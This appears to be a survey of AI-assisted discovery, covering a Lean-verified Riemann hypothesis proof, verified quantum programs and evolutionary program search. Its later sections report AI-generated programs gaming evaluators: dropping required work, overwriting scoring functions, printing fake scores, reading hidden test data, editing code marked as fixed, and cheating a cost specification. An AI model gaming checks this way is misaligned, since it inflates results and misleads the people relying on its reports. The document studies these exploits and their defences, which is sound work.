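The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which encodes the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that this real part is always 1/2, which gives the best possible error bound for estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026.

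The proof has been published only as Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code has 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, about one every 21 lines. Alpöge decided not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran past 250,000 pages.

#### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, and identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

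One of Claude's suggestions was to imitate a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses polynomials with repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Claude proposed using a chain of *theta lifts*, which carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links.

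Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November, when the proof of a more general hypothesis was complete. The proof uses ideas from across number theory, and Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of it. The project could still rely on those parts because the kernel had checked them.

The method is much less public than OpenAI's. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the work used. Nobody has published a count of tokens or agents either. If Claude wrote all the code between 6 October and 20 November, it averaged about 380,000 lines a day, which suggests but doesn't prove that many agents worked in parallel. Some of the code may be older.

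Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's account supports the point about guidance, and the attempt Anthropic reported in August had ended without a proof. But neither shows what Claude could do alone with the ideas that became available in October. The clearest lesson is that Alpöge chose the direction, where no checker could help, and Claude did much of the inventing and formalising that followed.

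One partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. AI proved it in October, and human experts were able to unpack the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A lower number makes a stronger theorem, but each number needs its own complete proof, so a search cannot use these numbers to compare unfinished arguments.

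#### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explain how they confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
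3. The theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The logic is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof.

Only the first check needed human judgment about mathematics, and it covered a short definition that experts had already examined. The others did not require anyone to understand the proof, although Maier reports that some runs took many hours. Thousands of such checks would take an evaluator loop too long, but it can check new lemmas separately as it goes.

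The guarantee also depends on the kernel. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people using AI models found a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some users worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner had recently written con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

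### Results from a single prompt

OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that counts 377 results, most from a single prompt, and contrasts them with Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results. The two counts may group the results differently.

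A single prompt means that nobody steered the work along the way, but one prompt can start an agent that works for hours, or many agents at once. These results are good evidence that models can complete some research-level proofs without human direction, but they are weak evidence about search until OpenAI discloses how many attempts it made and how long each one ran.

Two results from the same period concern the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and the multiplication of large whole numbers. The best known algorithms for both took about *n* log *n* steps for an input of size *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, which OpenAI published on 6 October. On 24 November, OpenAI showed that the Fourier transform takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations in the standard linear-circuit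 model, and that no algorithm of this kind can do better. If *n* is about a million, that is about 4.5*n* operations instead of 20*n*, ignoring constant factors.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how its models found these results. They could have come from one long line of reasoning, many parallel attempts or a team of agents.

The October algorithms improved the rate at which the work grows as *n* increases. An evaluator loop can run an algorithm and count its steps, but such a small gain may not show up at any size a computer could handle, so only a proof can establish it. The November result makes a claim about every possible circuit of a certain kind, which no collection of good examples could have settled either.

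### Quantum programs with proved costs

Google DeepMind combined Lean's exact checks with a score that can improve gradually. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that need fewer resources to run on future quantum computers. Nobody can test most of these programs, because the machines do not exist yet and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases.

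For most of the problems, the cost is the number of *qubits*, a quantum computer's basic units of memory, multiplied by the number of *T gates*, a kind of operation that is especially expensive on error-corrected machines. The search works as follows:

1. Researchers write a Lean file that specifies the task. It has blanks for the program, its cost, and the proofs that the program is correct and costs no more than stated.
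2. They start several teams of Gemini 4 agents with general instructions to reduce the cost, but no ideas specific to the problem. A team can be one agent or a hierarchy.
3. The agents fill in the blanks and use Lean's error messages to correct their work.
4. A separate verifier checks the proofs and confirms that the agents have not changed the theorems, the definitions or the permitted axioms.
5. The teams share verified programs, reusable lemmas and notes on dead ends in a wiki. At scheduled "conferences", they discuss ideas that nobody has proved yet.

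A program without a complete proof does not count, however promising it looks. But the teams can compare the resource use of any two verified programs, so they can gradually improve the best one.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | Over 108 million | 370,000 | Over 290 times |
| How hydrogen fuel slows particles in a fusion reaction | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
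| A chemical reaction driven by light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

On a fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

Where fast numerical tests exist, ordinary scored search can achieve most of the improvement. The largest reduction, for the arcsine function, owes little to formal proof. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and this alone lowered the cost to 415,000, about 260 times below the earlier figure. Lifting the restriction and relying on Lean then lowered the cost by another 11%. The published baseline dates from 2018, so the total factor of 290 may partly reflect how little attention the problem had received.

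The other problems show what proof makes possible. In the fusion problem, the main improvement was to move the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space before applying the electrical forces between the particles. There, a law of physics limits how many electrons can share a point, which lets the program take much larger steps. The final program has 12.8 times fewer steps, each with 1.42 times as many T gates, and the number of qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338. Together these changes account for nearly the whole reduction:

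12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338 ≈ 11.7

A search that made one small change at a time might well have rejected the steps that used more resources before it found the saving that justified them. In the enzyme problem, earlier researchers had considered giving each term in the calculation its own qubit but found this slightly worse than the standard method. The agents used those qubits for two purposes at once, which made the idea worthwhile and provided most of the saving. In both cases, the agents had to develop several connected changes and prove the result before the score improved, so the loop still relied on sustained work between one verified program and the next.

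Sharing between teams also helped. On the light-driven reaction, the lead passed between teams eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single improvement, a 34% cut, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. For the three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues traced the origin of each improvement made after both ways of sharing were available. On average, 61% of the reduction came from a team's own ideas, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki and shared Lean files. These figures are rough, because the share from other teams ranged from 13% to 63% and many proofs combined several sources. They also do not show what one team could have achieved with the whole budget.

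The notes on dead ends also saved work. One team proved that a tempting shortcut fails, and its note stopped two proposals from other teams. Proofs made the wiki safer to build on, because a team could use another's lemma without reviewing it.

People remained responsible for the specification. Some agents lowered their reported cost without improving the program, by taking advantage of how the file counted one type of gate, and people had to revise the specification. A specification can also exclude good ideas. The one for the enzyme fixed how the molecule was represented, although much of the recent progress in the field had come from better representations. Shirobokov and colleagues expect researchers to spend more of their time choosing problems, writing specifications and interpreting results.

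### Elliptic curves of high rank

Another race in 2026 shows how different a problem is when examples are enough. An *elliptic curve* is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians can combine two solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions to produce another such solution. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a limited set of exceptions. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

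Listing 32 independent solutions is enough to show that a curve has rank at least 32. A computer can quickly check that each one satisfies the equation and that none depends on the others. Unlike an unfinished proof, a curve that falls short can still be scored, because one with 30 independent solutions is better than one with 20. A search can also estimate which curves are promising before it looks for these solutions, by counting each curve's solutions in small finite number systems, where curves of high rank tend to have more than average.

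The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts with a family of curves that all have a fairly high rank, then looks for members with extra independent solutions. Elkies's construction gave the searches a space in which good candidates were common enough to find, as the skeleton and Edel's theory did for FunSearch. AI helped people explore that space further.

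The searches have not settled whether ranks have an upper limit, and either answer would need a proof. A new record only rules out upper limits below it, and failing to find a higher rank does not show that a limit exists.

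## High scores that do not solve the problem

Most evaluators are less exact than Lean's kernel or the test of an elliptic curve's rank, whose answers are certain. They might measure how fast a program runs in a simulator, or how many questions from a small sample it answers correctly. The winning candidate may then be the one whose score most overstates its quality.

An evaluator is *faithful* if a higher score means a better solution to the intended problem, even among candidates that a search has selected for their high scores. An evaluator that correctly ranks the programs people normally write may still fail once a search has tried thousands of unusual ones.

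A high score can be misleading in two ways. An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. *Noise* is random variation in the score, which lets a mediocre candidate do well by luck. Repeating the measurement usually lowers a lucky candidate's score but not an exploit's.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions

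Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each. One task was to order database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The task has three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score is 1,000,000/(1 + *M*), where *M* is the total time the workloads take.

A program returns a list of transaction numbers for each workload. The evaluator checks that no number repeats, but not that all 100 are present, so a program can finish sooner by leaving some out. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload. That took 46 units of time and scored 1,000,000/47, or 21,277, about four times the best earlier result.

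| System | Best score | Time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 200 | About 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

OpenEvolve's program is more worrying. It completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which put it 13% ahead of EvoX's valid schedule. A good search could easily produce a gain of that size, so the score alone would give nobody a reason to check the program.

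Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit, and a study with three runs would have had about a one in seven chance of seeing it. Running more searches therefore also tests the evaluator. The two runs also inflate AdaEvolve's average of 4,766 per run, the highest of the three systems. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, below EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229.

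Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work. Checking that each list contains all 100 numbers would close the gap in the evaluator. Several other groups have used the same task, and small differences between systems' scores on it deserve some suspicion.

### Missing checks and leaked answers

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar flaws in several evaluators while testing AgentDiscover. In one task, a program has to clean up a noisy signal, and the score rewards smoothness and correlation with the hidden clean version. The evaluator did not check the length of the output, and one program scored 0.9259 by returning only two samples. Two samples cannot zigzag, and they correlate almost perfectly with any other two that move in the same direction. With the length enforced, AgentDiscover's best score was 0.7948.

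The corrected evaluator can still score an over-smoothed output above the true clean signal, which gets only 0.727 because the smoothness measure penalises its natural oscillations. All five systems in the comparison scored above 0.727, so AgentDiscover's lead on this task is little evidence that it produced the best filter. The researchers left the formula unchanged so they could compare their scores with published ones.

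Another task is to rearrange the rows of a table so that a language model can reuse as much already processed text as possible. A program that discarded the table and returned one long row repeatedly scored 0.994, while the best valid arrangement scored 0.737. Some evaluators ran the candidate program in the same process as the scoring code, which let the program change the scoring. One program replaced the correlation function with a function that always returned a billion. Another printed a score of a billion and exited.

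In a load-balancing task, programs were supposed to prepare for a workload they had not seen, but some could read the file that contained it, which raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Banning certain words in the code did not prevent this, because a program can assemble a file's name from pieces. Even without the file, programs could print the data they received during scoring, and the harness passed this output back to the agent. Later programs contained the answers, and the best score rose from 0.153 to 0.201. This second exploit took more than one submission, so it relied on the system carrying information from one attempt to the next, which legitimate progress also requires.

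A search system may also fail to enforce its rules about which code a model may change. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports a high-scoring program in which the model had changed code marked as fixed. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied the model's edits, and its standard prompt did not mention them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a mathematician using AlphaEvolve describes a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

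### Exploits in mathematical problems

Mathematical evaluators are usually more exact, but Georgiev and colleagues still found exploits among their 67 problems. Many came from rounding, or from checking a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many.

One problem asks how few triangles a network can contain for each density of links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangles against links. The first evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a smaller area underneath. But the true boundary consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the area smaller than the theoretical minimum. The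 researchers then replaced the straight lines with a boundary that never understates the area, and the search converged to the correct curve.

Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) gives an example caused by rounding. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. A later version of the score penalised polygons with very short sides.

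### Selecting the luckiest candidate

Noise can mislead a search even when the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. Suppose *K* candidates are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will on average be too high by σκ, where

κ = *K* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*K*−1) d*z*

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below *z*, and the integral runs over all values of *z*. κ is the 2.5 mentioned earlier for 100 candidates, about 3.2 for 1,000, and about 4.9 for a million.

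Real candidates differ in quality, so selection does some good as well. If their true quality has standard deviation *s* and the measurement error has standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

When the error is twice as large as the real differences, only one fifth of the best candidate's apparent advantage is real. The best of 1,000 candidates then looks about 7.2*s* better than average, but its real improvement is only about 1.4*s*.

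*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the search had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, so a system that tests rewrites on few questions has many chances to accept a harmful change and record it as a gain.

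Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule over whole runs, possibly because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same questions, which already makes the simple rule stricter than it looks. Using more questions made the reported scores more accurate but improved the final instructions on only one of the two tasks in the main experiment.

### Searched scaffolds against a majority vote

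Gideoni and colleagues showed how noise can cancel out the benefit of a search. They used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to each design *scaffolds*, programs that combine several model calls to answer one question. The scaffolds used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and could make up to ten calls per question. The baseline was a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

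During the search, the systems scored each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for all the searched scaffolds but only about 5 for the majority votes, and every searched scaffold did worse than a majority vote on the 2025 questions.

Luck could account for the extra fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that repeating each question about 60 times would reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to 0.5 points. By that estimate, three repetitions would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true accuracy. When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds with ten repetitions, the scores on the 2024 questions fell too, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from independent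 sampling.

Sixty repetitions would cost 20 times as much as three, and each evaluation already costs between $1 and $10. The proposed remedy is an *evaluation cascade*, which measures every scaffold roughly and then retests the most promising fifth with more repetitions. If the first stage uses three repetitions and the second uses ten, each scaffold gets an average of 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 repetitions per question, half as many as if every scaffold got ten. The risk is that a good scaffold gets an unlucky first score and never reaches the second stage.

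The remedy also includes a new rule for picking the winner. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. Gideoni and colleagues therefore choose the scaffold most likely to beat all its rivals in a single run of each. With this rule and the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test and roughly matched a majority vote of ten. Better measurement improved the selection, but the search still found nothing clearly better than majority voting, which anyone could write in a few lines.

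### Defences and what they cost

The safest defence against rounding exploits is arithmetic that does not round, or interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and lower limit for every number. Tao also recommends scoring the worst case whenever a measurement is uncertain. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the largest possible sofa.

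However, making an evaluator exact can shrink the search space. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, so that the evaluator could tell exactly whether a point was on a line. Some valid arrangements cannot take this form, so the search could not find them.

Keeping candidate programs away from the scoring code prevents tampering. Farahbakhsh and colleagues run each program in a separate process, pass only its proposed solution to the evaluator, and hide its printed output and error messages from the agent. But hiding these messages removes information an agent could legitimately use to fix a crash.

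*Held-out tests*, which use data that played no part in the search, expose both luck and memorised answers. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolved coding agent that scored perfectly for working and secure code on 30 search tasks, where the original agent had a combined score of 46.7, but the perfect score was an artefact. In runs of another system, evolved agents repeatedly built the pattern of crashes in the search tasks into their own code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a milder case, in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity, and the gains were smaller on test data than during the search.

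Held-out data has to be plentiful. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The data also stops being held out once it is used to choose between candidates, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) has the search settle on a shortlist before the final evaluation. New data doesn't help if the same flawed code does the scoring, so the program that returned two samples would have scored just as well on fresh signals.

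A second checker can catch such cases if it works differently from the first. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate agent to read every program that passes evaluation. If the agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, the harness does not use it as a parent, so the exploit cannot spread through the population. This adds an agent session for every program that passes.

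A longer search also gives the reviewer more chances to miss an exploit. If the reviewer catches 99% of exploits and its mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that it misses at least one in a run that produces 200. A missed exploit may well have the highest score in the database.

### Noticing that a score is wrong

These defences work only after someone suspects what might go wrong. The researchers spotted the triangle exploit because mathematicians already knew the optimum and AlphaEvolve appeared to beat it. On an open problem the optimum is unknown, so an impossible score can look like a new record.

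The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and exploits were frequent. An AI critic caught many known weaknesses in the setup before each run, but new exploits still appeared during the search. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The evolved programs could be more than a thousand lines long, so participants mostly inspected pictures of the constructions and the pattern of scores over time. They often used short runs to find and fix problems with the evaluator before starting runs of several days.

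*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Whoever repairs the evaluator must remember the project's purpose through dozens of runs and check each surprising result against that purpose instead of the score. Short model calls were supposed to make such sustained coherence unnecessary.

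Some problems need much more of this work than others. The circle-packing checker is a few lines long, and many groups can reuse it without rethinking what counts as a packing. In a new field, nobody yet knows which shortcuts a search will find, and each repair gives the next search a different evaluator to exploit.

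## Research problems without a cheap automatic evaluator

Many research problems lack an evaluator that an evolutionary search can use. A test may cost too much to run thousands of times, or take so long that a search can complete only a few rounds. Some tests don't measure partial progress. Sometimes experts disagree about which result is better, or nobody has stated the problem yet.

| What is missing | Example | Difficulty for an evaluator loop |
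|---|---|---|
| An affordable test | Simulating every packet in a large computer network | Thousands of candidates need thousands of tests |
| A prompt result | A three-year clinical trial | Each generation has to wait for the one before |
| A graded signal | Explaining how a piece of DNA spreads between bacteria | A nearly correct explanation may fail the same test as a hopeless one |
| Agreement on what counts as better | Choosing between two theories that fit the data equally well | The ranking depends on whose standards the score reflects |
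| A stated problem | Deciding what a laboratory should study next | There are no candidates to score |

Many research problems lack both a quick, inexpensive test and an agreed standard for success. A new cancer drug, for example, needs slow and costly trials, and doctors may disagree about how much extra survival would justify serious side effects.

### Computer systems, where good evaluators are common

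Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used evolutionary search, mainly OpenEvolve, on 11 problems in networking, databases and other computer systems. They found that it works best when a problem has three properties:

- **The change is local.** A scheduler or load balancer is a small part of a system, and a model can rewrite it alone. Consensus protocols, through which separate machines agree on shared data, suit the method badly because communication, storage and failure detection all interact.
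- **The comparison is reliable.** It must be easy to tell which of two programs performs better and whether both still produce correct results. For an arbitrarily rewritten database query, no general method can establish that it still means the same as the original.
- **The test is fast and cheap.** If each test takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, a search can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

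The restriction to local changes reflects the limits of 2025 models, and coding agents have probably loosened it since. A better model may need fewer slow tests, but each test still takes as long to run.

One of the case studies concerned *spot instances*, spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount of 60% to 90% but can take back at any moment. A job has to finish by a deadline, and every interruption adds set-up time. The best published rule, Uniform Progress, compares the work done so far with the time elapsed. When a job falls behind, it runs on any available spot machine, even one that the company may soon take back, or on a full-price machine if there is none.

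OpenEvolve started from a simpler rule and ran for 400 iterations, which took five hours and cost less than $20. The best rule appeared at iteration 389. It tracks how steady the supply of spot machines has been and waits when the supply looks unreliable, if the deadline allows. It met every deadline and saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads.

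All these figures come from a simulator that replays records of when spot machines were available. The search used 30% of the records and the final test used all of them, so most of the test data played no part in finding the winning rule. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues ran the search on only one pattern of availability, and the resulting rule did worse on other patterns. They report no trial on a live cloud service, whereas Google confirmed the gain from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its own data centres.

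A simulator can replace an expensive test only if it reproduces the behaviour that matters under all the conditions in which the solution will be used. Cheng and colleagues say that it is hard to build simulators of operating systems and databases that are accurate and take little compute. They suggest an evaluation cascade that runs from a rough cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system.

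### The cost and delay of each test

If testing one candidate takes 100 hours of computing, testing 2,000 candidates takes 200,000 hours. Two thousand machines could finish all the tests in 100 hours, but only if every candidate existed at the start. If the best candidate comes from 15 successive improvements, as AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm did, the search takes at least 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks.

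More generally, if a search tests *N* candidates over *d* successive generations, each test takes time *t*, and *W* tests can run at once, the testing takes at least

*t* × max(*d*, *N*/*W*)

In the example, 134 machines are enough to test all 2,000 candidates in 15 rounds. Extra machines would let each generation include more candidates, which may make each improvement larger, but they would not shorten the 15 rounds.

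In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected typical testing times from mathematics, engineering and science. The last two columns below apply the same arithmetic to those times.

| Problem | One test | 2,000 tests, one at a time | 15 generations, unlimited parallel tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Spheres touching a central sphere | 0.62 seconds | 21 minutes | 9 seconds |
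| Trapping light in a small cavity | 10 hours | 2.3 years | 6 days |
| Controlling congestion in a large network | 11–27 hours | 2.5–6.2 years | 7–17 days |
| Charging a physical battery quickly | 4 days | 22 years | 60 days |

The times for the two mathematical problems cover only checking a finished answer, and running the evolved program that finds the answer takes much longer. The four days for the battery also cover only about 100 charging cycles, from which researchers can predict how long a cell will last. Testing the cell until it fails takes longer.

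In wet-lab biology, it is often easy to run tests in parallel, but the wait for results is harder to avoid. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so a generation of 134 candidates fits on five plates even with three wells per candidate. But if an assay takes a week because the cells need a week to grow, 15 generations take 15 weeks, however many plates the laboratory fills.

Clinical trials are far slower, and patients are scarce too. Fifteen successive three-year trials would take 45 years. Testing 2,000 candidate treatments on 200 patients each would require 400,000 patients. The United States has roughly 20,000 new cases of acute myeloid leukaemia a year, so trials for that disease would need every new patient for 20 years. Ethics committees would reject most of these trials anyway, because doctors cannot give patients a treatment just to rule it out.

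In field observation, researchers have to wait for events to occur. They can test a rule for forecasting large earthquakes on a new event only when one happens, and a single fault may go centuries between them. They can score a rule against old records in seconds, but those records contain few large earthquakes. After a search has compared thousands of candidate rules on the same records, the winner may fit those earthquakes by luck, and more funding cannot supply additional ones to test it on.

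### Partial progress and disagreement

A fast test may still give a search no partial scores to build on. The proof checker Lean, for example, either accepts a proof or rejects it. Explanations in biology can have the same problem. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system of cooperating agents that proposes research hypotheses. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. In two days it proposed that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria, which matched a finding researchers had made but not yet published. A hypothesis about a different part of the virus would get no partial credit in an experiment on viral tails, so a search could not approach the answer through rising scores.

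New theories can also go a long time without improving any obvious score. In 1543 Copernicus published a model of the planets with the Sun near the centre, but its predictions were only about as accurate as those of the older Earth-centred model. The large gain in accuracy came after 1609, when Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses. A search that kept theories only for their accuracy might well have discarded Copernicus's. Astronomers at the time also had no common score for the theory, because they disagreed about how much weight to give its simplicity and its conflict with the physics they knew.

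Engineers face a smaller version of this disagreement whenever they combine two measurements. For the table-rearranging task described earlier, Cheng and colleagues used the score

½ × (share of text reused) + ½ × 1 / (1 + running time)

When running time is measured in seconds, cutting it from one second to nearly zero adds 0.25 to the score, the same as raising the share of reused text by 50 percentage points. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on how often someone will run the program and how large the tables are.

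On another problem, the researchers struggled to decide how to weigh an even distribution of work against the time needed to calculate it. They suggest that future systems could show people pairs of solutions and infer the weights from their choices. This would help someone who can recognise a better solution but cannot write a formula for scoring it. If experts disagree, the inferred weights would depend on which experts made the choices.

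### Problems that nobody has stated

Before a search can begin, someone has to decide what to look for. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems about how they spend their research time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of it and evaluating them 20.1%. If a search could do both instantly, the rest of a project would still take 58.4% of the original time, so research would go at most

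1 / 0.584 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. The remaining work consists of formulating the problem, building the evaluator and writing up the result. Other AI tools may speed up the writing and the coding, but Cheng and colleagues say that their method makes choosing a problem neither easier nor harder. *Let the Barbarians In (2025)*, a follow-up to their study, likewise expects people to define the problems, steer the research and judge the results.

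One case study shows how much can depend on this choice. The task was to schedule database transactions under the constraints of an earlier paper, which did not let the program see in advance everything a transaction would do. OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best known scheduling rule, possibly because the models had seen it in training. Without a score to guide the decision, the researchers then changed the problem and let the program plan for a whole batch of known transactions with no tight limit on its running time. On this version, OpenEvolve found a new algorithm that produced shorter schedules.

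Citations would be a poor way to score research questions, because they arrive late and measure attention as well as value. A system that chose questions by how quickly they produced high scores would tend to favour questions that already have good evaluators.

### Proxy evaluators that change during the search

When the real test is slow or expensive, a search can instead use a *proxy evaluator*, a score that is easier to obtain. Like any evaluator, a proxy may be inaccurate on the unusual candidates that a search tends to find.

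Liu and colleagues showed this using a fluorescent protein with laboratory measurements for many of its variants. They fitted a proxy to variants close to the natural protein, then used it to guide a search. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Their system, Janus, tries to prevent this by evolving the proxies along with the candidates:

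1. A language model writes new candidates, starting from programs that have passed a real test.
2. Several proxy evaluators, which are also programs written by the model, estimate how good each candidate is.
3. The harness sends the most promising candidates to the real evaluator. Only those that pass can become parents.
4. The harness uses the real results to adjust the proxies' numerical settings and to give more weight to proxies that recommended good candidates. From time to time, the model writes new proxies.

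To choose candidates for the real test, Janus gives each one a priority of

*w*₁*ps* + *w*₂*pu* + *w*₃*v*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the candidate is valid, *s* is its predicted quality, *u* is the uncertainty of that prediction, and *v* measures how different it is from the current programs. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ balance the three terms. Janus therefore tests some candidates because their predicted quality is uncertain or because they are unusual. It also sends a few unranked candidates straight to the real evaluator, in case all the proxies are wrong in the same way.

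A language model can build a proxy using knowledge that a few test results could not supply. In one trial, Liu and colleagues had only 12 network simulations to predict how many computers could send data at once before the network began to lose it. Losses start abruptly when traffic exceeds capacity, and a language model can use that fact to write a rule with a sharp threshold. On eight other networks, the model's proxy missed the threshold by an average of half a step on the scale of tested computer counts, while the best conventional statistical method missed by about two steps.

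Liu and colleagues then compared Janus with a search that had no proxies on five design problems. The table shows how many real tests each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

| Problem | Without proxies | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network congestion | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
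| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Stocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59%, and Janus also finished with better solutions on all five problems. The results come from three runs per method, so the averages are more reliable than the figure for any one problem.

Using a poor proxy can be worse than using none. A conventional method that predicted a program's quality from how similar its code was to earlier programs did worse than the search without proxies on four of the five problems. Updating the proxies also helped. Without new proxies, the final improvement was 13% smaller on network congestion and 34% smaller on the optical problem.

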